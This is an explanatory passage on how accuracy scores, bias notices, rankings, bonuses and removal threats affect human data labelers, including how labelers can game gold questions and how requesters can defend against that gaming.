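Caruso and colleagues describe this kind of overcorrection in a mammography experiment. People who got summaries that exaggerated how much they had missed became too ready to report cancer, reversing the usual effect. The summaries came after blocks of images, so periodic reports, like instant corrections, can move thresholds. The meta-analysis found no effect of such summaries, but it had only six comparisons, all from one publication.

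Requesters can also overcorrect when they adjust the data without telling anyone. Some participants in the blast-cell experiment gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Epping and colleagues used each person's gold answers to adjust that person's other probabilities. With matched gold questions, this raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. A second adjustment, applied to the average of nine people's answers, worked far better. It missed about 9% of blast cells and wrongly flagged 3% of other cells. When the requester needs only better labels, correcting the combined answers may be safer than asking each person to change.

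### General reminders about groups and topics

A labeler can have a sensible threshold overall and still apply it unfairly. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a model on existing crowdworkers' labels and tested it on tweets that those workers had considered inoffensive. The model wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

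Sap and colleagues then tested whether a notice could change the labels themselves. They collected five judgments on each of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers. One group (110 people) saw only the tweet. A second (143 people) also saw its likely dialect, and a third (81 people) saw the author's likely race. When the tweet was in African American English, they answered the question of whether it could offend anyone as follows:

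| What workers saw | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Tweet and race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

Both notices significantly reduced the offensiveness ratings. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them themselves, only the race notice had a significant effect, reducing "yes" answers from 26.9% to 18.0%.

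The experiment had no answer key, so the new labels may not all have been better. Some workers might have stopped flagging tweets that really were abusive. The notices also explained that certain words are usually harmless when Black speakers use them, which comes close to telling workers the answer. The instructions warned that people whose responses were "very different from what we're looking for" might get less work in future. Some workers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Still, labelers who don't know how speakers of a dialect use a word need that information, whatever their attitudes.

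Other labelers may know the facts but let their opinions influence their answers. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed comparing workers' stated opinions on a topic with their labels on it (*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*). In a follow-up, they found that people with strong opinions tended to give biased labels, and that warnings could reduce the bias (*Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, 2019). But someone with firm views on immigration may still label posts about it fairly, so the requester should check a worker's labels before telling the worker they are biased.

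Publicity can also work as a general reminder. Pope, Price and Wolfers, in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), studied professional basketball referees before and after newspapers covered research on racial bias in their foul calls. The bias had persisted until the coverage, then disappeared. This was not a randomized experiment, and the referees had learned both that the bias existed and that people were watching for it. A private notice would tell labelers only that the bias existed.

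### Personal bias scores

These reminders let people assume that the problem lies with somebody else. Alesina, Carlana, La Ferrara and Pinotti (2024), in *Revealing Stereotypes*, tested a personal message on Italian teachers, who gave immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils of comparable ability. The researchers told some teachers their own scores on an implicit-association test before the teachers assigned grades, and the grade gap narrowed.

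In a second experiment, showing teachers their own scores had a similar average effect to giving them a general message about bias. But the teachers with the strongest stereotypes responded only to their own scores. This result is the best reason to think that personal feedback could work on labelers who would not respond to a general notice, although grading pupils one knows is very different from labeling strangers' posts.

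Learning their scores may also lead people to change their behavior when they don't need to. An earlier version of the study found that the test scores predicted how mathematics teachers graded immigrants, but not how literature teachers did. Both groups raised immigrants' grades after learning their own test scores. The literature teachers may have overcorrected, although their grading could have been unfair in ways the test didn't detect.

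An implicit-association test measures how quickly someone sorts words or pictures when two categories, such as "immigrant" and "bad", share a key. The same person can get quite different scores on different days, and the scores poorly predict what an individual will do. They can be useful for studying averages across many teachers, but they are weak evidence that a particular labeler treats people unfairly.

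A requester has much better evidence in the labels themselves. It can write pairs of posts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, and place the two versions far apart in the work. Suppose a labeler judges 40 pairs, flagging only the African American English version in eight and only the other version in two. A labeler with no bias would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. A split of 32 to 8 in 160 pairs would be very unlikely to occur by chance. As with weekly accuracy checks, the chance of at least one false accusation grows with the number of groups the requester checks.

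Even a clear difference in how a labeler treats the two items in a pair may not be an error, because the same word can mean different things when different people use it. Before scoring anyone on a pair, the requester has to decide whether the guideline calls for treating both items the same.

The requester should also check for overcorrection within each group. A labeler who learns that they over-flag African American English might let real threats through when the writer uses that dialect. The labeler could then flag the two dialects at equal rates but miss more harm in one. Comparing the groups on both misses and wrong flags would reveal this.

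No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given labelers personal scores for social bias and then measured their later work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined a different bias in 2,784 people who checked data they believed an AI system had extracted from company reports. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, while those who liked automation trusted it too much. The researchers did not test whether telling people about their attitudes would help.

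In the closest recent study on social bias, *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowdworkers were asked to judge the fairness of short texts and explain how their own identity and experience had shaped each judgment. Some changed their views as they reflected, and many worked more slowly and considered other perspectives. The study had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy. It also found that the task, which took 32 minutes on average, was emotionally demanding because workers had to reveal personal experiences.

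A bias score could feel even more threatening, because it can sound like an accusation of prejudice. Labelers may respond by disputing the test or avoiding certain topics instead of examining their answers. A requester can lower that risk by showing the labeler the pairs of posts and asking why the answers differ before calling the difference a bias, since the labeler may know something about the dialect that the requester does not.

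## How scores, rankings and threats of removal affect effort and anxiety

Even an accurate score can make someone's work worse. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 131 studies of feedback. According to CEBMa, a center that reviews research for managers, the studies covered 12,652 people, and feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. That would move an average person to about the 66th percentile. But in more than a third of the 607 comparisons, people who got feedback did worse than people who got none.

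Chance alone probably doesn't explain so many bad results. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, a comparison between two groups of 48 people (an average study split in half) would come out negative only about 2% of the time, and even with ten people in each group, only about 18%. Feedback must have been useless or harmful in some of the settings researchers tested.

### Attention to the task or to oneself

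Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), argue that people compare feedback with a goal and try to close any gap they notice. But attention is limited, and feedback may shift it to the details of the task, to how hard one is trying, or to oneself. They predict that feedback helps less as attention moves toward the self, because thinking about oneself takes attention from the task and stirs up emotions that interfere with it.

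A labeler who learns that the guideline allows slurs quoted for teaching can apply this to the next quotation. Learning that they are among the worst labelers on the project may instead make them wonder how long the job will last.

In the 1996 data, feedback had weaker effects when it included praise or destructive criticism. Whether it reported success or failure made no difference on average. If the theory is right, adding compliments to a bad score won't make the score more useful.

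This evidence comes from comparing studies that also differed in their tasks and participants, so something other than attention could explain the pattern. Kluger and DeNisi say they have no good theory of why feedback works better on some tasks than on others. They found that its effects were more positive when the task was simple or familiar, and remark that the people who most need feedback may benefit least from it. That would include a new labeler struggling with subtle cases. But their theory of feedback is mainly about motivation, and an expert's explanation can also teach labelers something they didn't know, as it did in the nutrition experiments.

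Kluger and DeNisi's main practical advice is to combine feedback with a clear goal. For labeler A, who missed 15 of 50 harmful replies, the goal could be to miss no more than 8 of the next 50.

### Feedback to doctors

The largest body of evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where "audit and feedback" means measuring how clinicians work and showing them the results. The latest version of Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback*, published in 2026, covers 292 randomized trials found in searches up to June 2020. In most trials the recipients were doctors, and the feedback was usually about prescribing or ordering tests.

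Across 558 outcomes from 177 studies, the share of cases in which clinicians did what they were supposed to do rose by a median of only 2.7 percentage points, and about a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline. When the reviewers gave larger studies more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points (interval 4.1 to 8.2). Many clinicians also got training or reminders, and gains tended to be larger with more of this extra support.

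Feedback seemed to work better when it was about the individual rather than the team, came from a colleague the person already knew, allowed discussion, and included a plan for improvement. Comparing clinicians with top performers or a set benchmark was associated with larger gains, but comparing them with the average of all their peers was not. These findings come mostly from comparisons between trials, and Cochrane says they need confirmation.

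Clinicians who performed worse at the start improved more, which seems to contradict Kluger and DeNisi's remark about the people who need feedback most. But a doctor who orders too many tests usually knows how to order fewer, while a labeler with a low score may not know how to tell a veiled threat from a joke and might need teaching before a target could help.

Cochrane also found, unexpectedly, that repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. The trials that repeated their feedback may have differed in other ways, so repetition may not be the cause. Still, the finding suggests that a requester shouldn't assume a weekly score will work better than an occasional one.

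### Workers who learned their rank

*Rankings and Social Tournaments* (Barankay, 2011) tested rank feedback on Mechanical Turk. Workers looked at photographs of walls and pavements and answered four questions about each, such as whether it was in focus or showed any cracks. They earned five cents per picture, regardless of accuracy.

Barankay then invited 284 of them back by email. Half of the emails gave the worker's rank for accuracy on each of the four questions. The ranks had no effect on pay. Of the 142 workers who got no ranks, 88 came back (62%), compared with 59 of the 142 who got them (42%). Barankay describes this as a 30% reduction, though a drop from 88 to 59 is 33%. Those who came back after seeing their ranks also did 22% fewer pictures, 15.3 on average instead of 19.6.

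Together, the two effects cut the group's output almost in half, from about 1,725 pictures to about 900. The drop in returning workers is the stronger finding, because Barankay assigned the emails at random. The 22% figure compares only workers who chose to return, and the ranks may have affected who did. It also doesn't measure the quality of their work. A requester might accept losing half of its output if the most careful workers stayed, but Barankay found no sign that rank feedback selectively brought back the most productive people.

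Telling workers that they had done well may have been less discouraging. The feedback had no significant effect on workers who ranked in the top ten on at least one question, but its effect on them also did not differ significantly from its effect on everyone else. Top-ten workers were much less likely than the others to return, whether or not they heard about their rank. This may be because people who had done only a few pictures could easily get them all right and so rank above someone who had done a hundred with a few mistakes.

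The emails may also have discouraged workers for reasons other than rank. Workers knew how many pictures they had done, but the ranks gave them their first information about their accuracy. A message giving the percentage they got right might have discouraged some of them too. The fourth question asked for an opinion of the picture's overall quality, so Barankay ranked their "accuracy" on something with no objective answer. A labeler ranked on contested safety questions could reasonably object to the same thing.

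Workers who say they want rankings don't necessarily choose jobs that provide them. Barankay offered workers two jobs that were identical except that one promised feedback on their rank. The job with rank feedback was chosen by 76 workers, and the one without it by 254. In a survey after the experiment, about three quarters said they would like to know how they compared with others, but their answers had almost no correlation with the job they had picked.

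### People who worked harder after being ranked

In an Oxford laboratory, by contrast, rankings raised scores. In *First-place loving and last-place loathing* (Gill, Kissová and colleagues, 2016), 306 students found words in a grid of letters and added pairs of numbers. They worked in groups of 17 for six rounds and earned £2.50 per round regardless of their scores. Those who learned their rank after each round scored about 20% higher than those who learned only their own score.

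Gill and colleagues also studied which ranks made people work hardest. Students who came first were probably better at the task and would tend to do well in the next round anyway, so the researchers compared students with tied scores, whose ranks were decided by a random draw. Any later difference between these students, on average, had to come from the rank itself. In the first round, the researchers also compared students from different groups who had the same score but different ranks because they faced different competitors.

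Students who had just come first scored 21% above the average for the ranked groups, and those who had come last scored 12% above it. Students in ninth or tenth place scored 11% below it, but still higher than students who got no rank. The pattern is based on 350 observations, about 20 for each rank. Tied students were usually only a place or two apart, so the researchers had to estimate the overall curve by combining many small comparisons.

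The students' gains, like the losses Barankay found, were in the quantity of work. The students weren't penalized for wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a ranking makes people more careful.

### Contests, leaderboards and bonuses

Rank matters more to workers when it decides who gets paid. In *The Negative Effect of Feedback on Performance in Crowd Labor Tournaments*, Straub, Gimpel and Teschner (2014) ran contests on Mechanical Turk. On average, workers performed better in a contest than when paid per piece, but telling them their rank during the contest reduced their performance. Workers who were behind stopped altogether, and those who were ahead eased off.

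Straub, Gimpel and colleagues (2015), in *How (not) to Incent Crowd Workers*, found a similar reaction to feedback in two-person contests. Workers tended to quit when facing a strong rival and to finish with less effort when facing a weak one. Overall, the contests did no better than piece-rate pay, which is simpler to run.

Both reactions make sense if workers care mainly about the prize. Extra effort is then worthwhile only if it could change who wins, which is unlikely when a worker is far behind or far ahead. Without feedback, workers don't know they are in either position, so they have a reason to keep trying.

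Jin, Carman and Xie (2016), in *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments*, tested a live leaderboard with anonymous names on a task closer to labeling for AI. Crowdworkers judged whether documents were highly relevant, relevant or irrelevant to a search. The researchers already had experts' answers, so they could update each worker's position after every page of five documents.

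| What workers got | Accuracy without a leaderboard | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 45.4% | 47.9% |
| $1 bonus for the top ten | 42.6% | 46.9% |
| Bonus and test questions | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Bonus and test questions, larger repeat | 51.2% | 52.9% |

Only the difference in the last row, 1.7 points among 197 workers, is statistically significant. Jin and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard needs a bonus to be effective. A bonus may well help, but these results don't establish that it is necessary. The gain without a bonus was 2.5 points, slightly larger than the gain in the final repeat with one. That earlier experiment had only 40 to 50 workers in each group, which may be why its result wasn't significant. The researchers also used different documents in different experiments, and in the first two they tried more than one kind of leaderboard (the table shows the better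 one each time).

Jin and colleagues left out everyone who judged fewer than 50 documents. This avoids unreliable accuracy figures, but it also excludes anyone who saw their low position on the leaderboard and quit before reaching that number. Their experiments could find a gain in accuracy even if the leaderboard also drove people away, as the ranks did in Barankay's experiments.

### What might reconcile the results

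The experiments differed in several ways that could matter:

| Experiment | Did rank affect pay? | Could people easily leave? | Effect of showing rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barankay | No | Yes | Fewer returned, and they did less |
| Gill and colleagues | No | No, they were in a 90-minute session | About 20% higher scores |
| Straub and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Some quit, others eased off |
| Jin and colleagues, final repeat | Yes, for the top ten | Yes, but the analysis left out early leavers | 1.7 points more accurate |

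The most important difference is probably whether people could leave. Gill and colleagues' students had no internet access and nothing else to do, so working harder was the obvious response to a bad rank. A Mechanical Turk worker who got a bad rank could take another job.

Timing may matter too. The students knew from the start that they would get a rank after every round, so they could work hard to avoid a bad one. Barankay's workers got theirs by email after finishing, and most had chosen a job that didn't mention ranking. The students also had five chances to respond to a rank in the same room with the same people, while Barankay's workers were only invited to come back.

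Prizes could explain why being in the middle of the ranking is sometimes discouraging and sometimes not. The Oxford students had no prize to compete for, and those in the middle had no first place to defend or last place to escape. A bonus for the top ten gives someone in twelfth place a good reason to try harder, but gives someone in ninetieth much less reason.

No single experiment has varied all of these conditions, so this explanation is partly guesswork. Gill and colleagues list five earlier experiments with flat pay in which rank feedback raised performance, and one in which it had no effect. They found mixed results in other settings, such as those with performance pay. Labelers who work through online platforms can usually leave, so Barankay's result is more relevant to them than the laboratory result. Salaried labelers on long contracts might react more like the students, at least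 until they find another job.

### Staying and doing better

Effects on who stays are easy to confuse with effects on how well people work. *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation* (Hijikata and Ishizaki, 2025) measured both among 645 workers on CrowdWorks, a Japanese platform. The workers decided which of two similar wildflowers each of 20 photographs showed. They could then stop or do another 20. One version of the job gave no feedback, one told workers their percentage of right answers, and one did that and also paid a 50% bonus for scoring at least 80%.

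Feedback alone did not change the share of all workers who continued. Hijikata and Ishizaki concluded that it did encourage workers who had scored at least 80% on the first set to continue. But their test compared the feedback group with all the other groups combined, including the bonus group, in which unusually few people continued, so it doesn't show that workers with feedback were significantly more likely to continue than workers without it.

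Workers offered the bonus were clearly more likely to leave, especially if they had scored below 80%. These low scorers had just learned that they had missed the bonus, and may have doubted that they would earn it next time. The reason high scorers also left is less obvious. Hijikata and Ishizaki suggest that the money made the task feel less worth doing for its own sake. A simpler possibility is that the bonus satisfied them. The paper doesn't describe assigning workers to the three versions at random, so the groups might have differed from the start.

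Feedback did not improve accuracy for either group. High scorers stayed at about 86%. Low scorers did much better on the second set in all three versions, including the one without feedback, as expected from practice and regression to the mean.

On the second set, low scorers who had been offered the bonus did significantly better than low scorers in the other two versions. But when Hijikata and Ishizaki compared each person's second score with their first, the improvement did not differ significantly between versions. The bonus may have made some people try harder, or the less confident ones may have left.

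Hijikata and Ishizaki recommend feedback with a bonus when quality matters most, and feedback alone when quantity does. The advice on quality is reasonable for a requester who only wants higher average quality from the workers who stay. There is little evidence for the advice on quantity, since feedback alone did not keep more workers overall.

Telling people how far they have got, without judging their work, may do more to keep them working. Bernaschina, Catallo and colleagues (2015), in *On the Role of Task Design in Crowdsourcing Campaigns*, had 253 crowdworkers decide whether images were related to cooking. Some could see how much they had earned and how many images were left, but not how accurate they were. These workers labeled significantly more images than the others, 85% more in one version of the job. The paper's text describes a small decline in accuracy with the progress display,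 but some of its figures show a rise. A bonus for each correct answer raised accuracy.

### Threats of removal

Removing low scorers raises average accuracy even if nobody tries harder, so experiments have to test the effect of the threat separately. Amazon's face-labeling experiment can't isolate that effect, because every group that got feedback also got a warning or a bonus.

Jin and colleagues' third experiment shows that a removal rule can easily exclude ordinary workers. They required at least 60% accuracy on test questions, although workers in their earlier experiments had averaged only about 45%. Workers had to pass a five-question quiz before starting. If the same 60% minimum applied to the quiz, they needed three right answers, and someone with a true accuracy of 53%, about the average among those who went on to do the work, would fail 44% of the time.

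The threat of removal may also affect labelers who are in no danger of it. A careful labeler who doesn't know the cutoff, or how much one bad week counts, might slow down on every item or avoid difficult projects. Kluger and DeNisi expected feedback to be less effective in any setting that threatens people's view of themselves. Losing one's income is a more practical threat, but it could distract a labeler in the same way.

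### Measured stress and guesses about it

None of these experiments on rank and bonuses reports how anxious people felt. Barankay counted the workers who came back, and Gill and colleagues counted words and sums. Barankay mentions that workers who quit after seeing their rank may have been upset, or may have decided that they were bad at the task and would do better elsewhere.

Kluger and DeNisi describe research that measured mood directly and found that people felt better the further their results were above the standard they used for comparison, and worse the further they were below it. People were also more aroused, meaning more alert or agitated, when the gap was large in either direction. A labeler who expects 90% will probably feel worse and more agitated after scoring 65% than after scoring 88%. But an unexpectedly good score can also raise arousal, so arousal is not the same as anxiety.

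Other experiments measure what people will do to avoid a bad experience. Gill and colleagues mention one in which the lowest-ranked participants were willing to pay to keep their rank private. This is good evidence that they disliked exposure, but it doesn't show how long the dislike lasted or whether it affected their health.

Being watched can change how people work even when nobody gives them a score. Kluger and DeNisi describe an experiment in which people had to pick the odd one out of three lights. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hands faster once they had decided, but took slightly longer to start moving, though that delay could be due to chance. If labelers react similarly to monitoring software, they might click faster without judging any better. However, the experiment measured speed, not stress, and sitting beside an experimenter is very different from having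 software record your keystrokes.

Office employees may also react differently to monitoring than labelers do. They usually have a manager they can ask about a bad score, and a bad score seldom stops their pay the same day. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, most suspended data workers went unpaid. A warning is probably more frightening when it can lead to lost pay so quickly, but the survey didn't compare workers who got warnings with similar workers who didn't.

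Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media, do work similar to safety labeling. They may see disturbing material all day while also having to meet targets for speed and accuracy, so if they are more stressed than other office workers, the cause could be the material, the targets, or both. Their experience is a good reason to worry about safety labelers and red-teamers, who may see similar material, but it can't show how much stress comes from being scored.

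A requester could test how different kinds of feedback affect stress by giving each kind to a random group of labelers and asking them a few standard questions about stress before and afterward. The test would have to include people who quit, because otherwise the feedback that drove away the most anxious labelers might appear to be the least stressful.

### Public scores, ranks and warnings

Publishing people's scores doesn't seem to make them work much harder. Gill and colleagues showed some students their rank on a screen, gave it to others on a card, and made a third group stand up while the experimenter announced everyone's rank. The three groups did not differ significantly in how hard they worked. Of the earlier studies they list, four found little or no difference between public and private ranks. Two found better performance with public ranks, though people in one of those studies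 also used their time less efficiently. Since some people will pay to avoid exposure, private scores are the better default.

Ranks are also less reliable than they look. Suppose 100 labelers all have a true accuracy of 82% and each answers 20 gold questions. About two of them will get everything right and about two will score 60% or less, so the ranking will have a top and a bottom even though everyone is equally accurate. A labeler who gets 17 right instead of 16 will move up by about 22 places. Longer tests make ranks more reliable, but a labeler who improves can still fall if others improve more.

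A plain accuracy score avoids this, but people need something to compare it with. Jin and colleagues showed some workers their own accuracy and the group's average, without a leaderboard. Those workers were 43.2% accurate, compared with 45.4% for workers who saw neither, a difference that could be due to chance. Cochrane's results suggest comparing people with top performers or a benchmark instead of the average. For labelers, a fair benchmark would be how often the requester's own researchers agree with one another on the same kind of item.

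A requester may need to give a labeler both advice and a warning. Advice addresses particular mistakes, and Cochrane's results suggest that it should come with a plan and from someone the labeler knows. A warning explains what will happen if the labeler's scores don't improve. Withholding it would spare the labeler some worry but also take away the chance to prevent that outcome. The requester can give the warning separately, with the cutoff, the number of items behind the score and the date of the next decision, so that a labeler who hears only about a misread guideline can take it as a lesson.

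## How feedback can be gamed, and what limits it

A fair warning helps low scorers improve, but its details may also help them pass without improving. What a labeler can do with feedback depends on what it reveals:

| What the labeler learns | How they could use it without doing better work |
|---|---|
| The right answer to an item | Memorize it and tell colleagues |
| Which items are tests | Work carefully only on items that look like tests |
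| How the requester calculates the score | Give whichever answer scores best, such as the one most people would choose |
| What a reviewer likes | Write to that reviewer's taste, for example with longer explanations |
| Which signs make reviewers suspicious | Hide those signs |

Labelers can respond in these ways without meaning to cheat. One who asks colleagues how they handled a quoted slur may leak a gold question, and others can drift toward the majority.

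Requesters also accidentally reveal which items are tests. If a labeler's running accuracy updates after every item, any change in the number shows that the last item was a gold question and whether they got it right. Updating the number weekly avoids this.

### How a pool of gold questions leaks

Suppose a requester has 200 gold questions and draws one at random for each test. After 100 tests, the chance that a labeler has not seen a given question is (1 − 1/200)^100, or about 61%, so the labeler will have seen about 39% of the pool. If ten labelers take 100 tests each and share notes, the exponent becomes 1,000, and together they will have seen about 99%.

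With visible gold, those notes can include the right answers. Someone who recognizes 39% of the test questions and clicks at random on the other yes-or-no questions will score about 70% on average, which was the minimum score for the *MultiProSE* dataset. The same person would score almost 100% with notes from all ten labelers.

If the requester never gives anyone the same question twice, labelers can't use their own notes, but they can still use each other's. A larger pool of questions helps, though the requester would need 2,000 to bring the ten labelers' share back down to 39%.

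Hidden gold is safer because labelers don't see the answers. But each gold question goes to many more people than an ordinary item does, so labelers who compare notes may notice which questions they share. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, studied software that would make this comparison automatically. In a simple model of a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones, the software recognized gold questions more than 99.9% of the time once 50 labelers had used it.

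Checco and colleagues also replayed the records of two real jobs in which crowdworkers had classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that workers would answer properly only when the software marked a question as a likely gold question. The workers' average accuracy on gold questions would have stayed above the 70% cutoff in both jobs. They would have needed only a fifth of their original time in some versions of the first job, and about half in the second.

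These savings depend on everyone taking part. If only 10% of workers shared information, they would save almost no time. The simulated workers also did as little work as the software allowed, and real people may do more.

Checco and colleagues had 244 workers decide whether clothing reviews mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group saw a reliable mark on every gold question, another saw unreliable marks, and a third saw none. Reliable marks raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, with no significant change in total time. Workers who saw them spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the others, getting 89.0% of the unmarked questions right, compared with 65.9% for the same kind of question in the group without marks. Unreliable marks made no significant difference to accuracy or time.

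Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have reduced workers' stress. But workers in a pilot averaged 89.7% on the ordinary questions, so the group without marks may just have been unusually weak. The workers also knew that the requester had supplied the marks as part of an experiment. Workers who secretly used such software to save time might well behave more like the simulated workers.

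### When reviewers suspect AI

Reviewers also have to decide what to tell a labeler they suspect of using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document, obtained by 404 Media, about contractors who work on OpenAI's models. The document tells reviewers not to explain to labelers why they suspect AI use, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. It also forbids reviewers from using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

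Reviewers look for signs that someone copied answers from an AI, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Someone who learns that frequent dashes gave them away can remove the dashes next time, and may tell others to do the same. The requester would then lose a useful sign and pay for more copied answers while believing they were human judgments. This is a good reason to keep the list of signs private.

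But honest people can show the same signs. An experienced labeler may be fast, and anyone who explains hundreds of similar decisions will repeat phrases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelers use AI, and reviewers identify 40 of them but also suspect 19 of the 950 honest labelers (2%). Then almost a third of the 59 suspects are innocent.

An innocent suspect who isn't told the reason for an accusation can do little except deny it. A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of their work. An honest contractor would have had to guess what that meant. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes people immediately once it has confirmed that they used AI, so someone could lose their job if Mercor makes a mistake.

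Secrecy can also keep reviewers from discovering that a sign is misleading, because people wrongly flagged because of it can't challenge it. One contractor told Cox that people often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. The examples may mostly be clear cases, or colleagues may be reinforcing each other's suspicions. A list that many reviewers know is hard to keep secret, and several of the signs have now appeared in the press.

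A requester can give a suspected labeler a fair chance to respond without revealing the list. It can tell them it suspects AI use, show them the suspect work and ask how they reached their answers. Few people remember one decision among hundreds, so a short supervised task of the same kind would be better evidence than their explanation. Someone other than the first reviewer should then decide. Some workers may also have a legal right to reasons for the decision.

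Looking for signs of AI use doesn't catch people who give bad answers of their own. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose a response at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Gold questions could expose this if the contractor couldn't recognize them.

### Separating lessons from tests

The simplest protection is to keep teaching gold and audit gold apart. Labelers see the answers and explanations for teaching gold, so the requester should assume that everyone will soon know them. Audit gold stays hidden, and only labelers' results on it count toward pay or removal.

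If the requester assigns questions to the teaching and audit pools at random, it can also check whether the lessons work. Suppose a labeler gets 95 of 100 teaching questions right when they come up again, but only 80 of 100 audit questions. That gap is too large to plausibly be chance, though the same percentage gap could be chance with only 20 questions of each kind. It suggests that the labeler remembers the answers but can't yet apply the rule to new cases. This can happen to honest labelers too, so the gap is weaker evidence of cheating than of a need to explain the rule differently.

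Audit gold can still leak when the requester reuses it. Suppose ten labelers who share notes answer a combined 100 test questions a week from a pool of 200. If the requester replaces a random quarter of the pool every week, the group will eventually recognize about 54% of the questions at the start of each week and 72% at the end. Replacing the oldest questions first lowers these figures only to about 45% and 67%.

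New gold questions are expensive. Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% in one of their jobs would add 54% to its cost. They also tested a cheaper defense, always showing the gold question that workers had seen least, but it made no significant difference.

The requester can have a trusted reviewer judge a random sample of the labeler's submitted work instead of using a pool of test items. Labelers can't memorize the tests because the sample is chosen only after the work is finished. But each check takes expert time, and the result depends on which reviewer does it.

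Requesters sometimes look for people who answer ordinary questions much faster than gold questions, which have known answers. Checco and colleagues warn that this can flag honest workers who are quick or who take extra care when they recognize a test. Asking labelers to repeat some of their earlier items requires no answer key, but anyone who notices a repeat can give the same answer as before.

Delaying feedback lets the requester retire a gold question before anyone learns its answer. But a labeler who has misread the guideline may repeat the mistake until the next report. For serious misunderstandings, early correction is probably worth losing a few gold questions.

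Group feedback can also hide individual tests. The requester might tell the whole team, "Many of you are flagging slurs that the model quotes in order to explain them. The guideline allows this." A labeler who already flags too few slurs could then flag even fewer, so group messages work best for errors that most of the team share.

When giving feedback to an individual labeler, the requester can describe the type of error without revealing the test items: "You missed 15 of 50 harmful replies, and most of them were veiled threats." It can also include new examples that it has never used as tests. This keeps the test items usable for audits and may teach more than revealing a single answer would, since the labeler has to apply the rule to other items. But the labeler can't check whether the answer key was right about those 15 replies. If the labeler disputes the result, someone independent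 should review the items, or the requester should reveal some of them and replace them.

### Bonuses for passing hidden tests

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* tested whether disguised gold questions distinguish careful labelers from careless ones better than obvious attention checks do. Ninety participants recruited through the website Prolific chose the safer of two AI replies to each of nine prompts, a task very close to safety labeling.

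Two of the nine comparisons were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which reply to choose. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven comparisons:

| Type of gold question | Got both right | Missed at least one | Gap |
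|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Obvious | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated the two groups slightly better, but the gap was only four points wider. With so few people and seven comparisons each, that difference could easily be chance.

The obvious checks also had a flaw, because the researchers chose at random which reply the added sentence would tell people to choose. In one case, it was a reply explaining how to make a former partner feel bad, although the task was to pick the safer reply. Somebody who followed the main instruction would have failed the check, which could make the obvious checks look worse at identifying careful people than they are.

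The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered one. It also doesn't test leakage, because people saw each question once and got no feedback between questions.

Its method of choosing gold questions could make refreshing the pool cheaper. The researchers had an AI reward model select the comparisons it was most certain about. In most of the six datasets they checked, the reward model's choice matched the recorded human preference more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of comparisons. They recommend that experts check the selection, but even then, a labeler who copied answers from an AI model would probably pass most tests chosen this way. Such tests are also of little use for judging how someone handles doubtful cases.

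A bonus with a fixed cutoff also gives labelers little reason to do much better than the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 80% correct. To have a 95% chance of earning the bonus, a labeler needs a true accuracy of about 90% on a 20-question test, but only about 83% on a 500-question test. The longer test measures accuracy better, but it also lets a labeler who knows the rules safely put in less effort and stay just above the cutoff.

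The paper's mathematical model predicts this response from labelers who weigh pay against effort. It also estimates how far the requester's results fall short of what they would be if the requester could observe effort directly. With n gold questions, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a cutoff bonus, and to 1/n when pay rises steadily with the score. Starting from 100 questions, halving the shortfall would take about 320 with a cutoff and 200 with steadily rising pay. These numbers are only a rough guide because the rates describe what happens as n grows large, but the model gives a good reason to reward improvement above the minimum.

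### Paying labelers for matching one another

Peer prediction avoids gold questions by basing a labeler's pay on how their answers relate to other people's. Simply paying for matches would be a mistake, because two labelers who mark everything harmless without reading would match every time and earn more than two who did the work.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, suggested subtracting the matches one would expect anyway, given how often each labeler uses each label on other items. If two labelers mark shares h₁ and h₂ of items as harmful, then on average

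payment per item = share of matches − [h₁h₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)].

This is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. Suppose half the replies are harmful, and an honest labeler judges 90% of the harmful replies and 90% of the harmless ones correctly. Half the replies of each type also contain a swear word.

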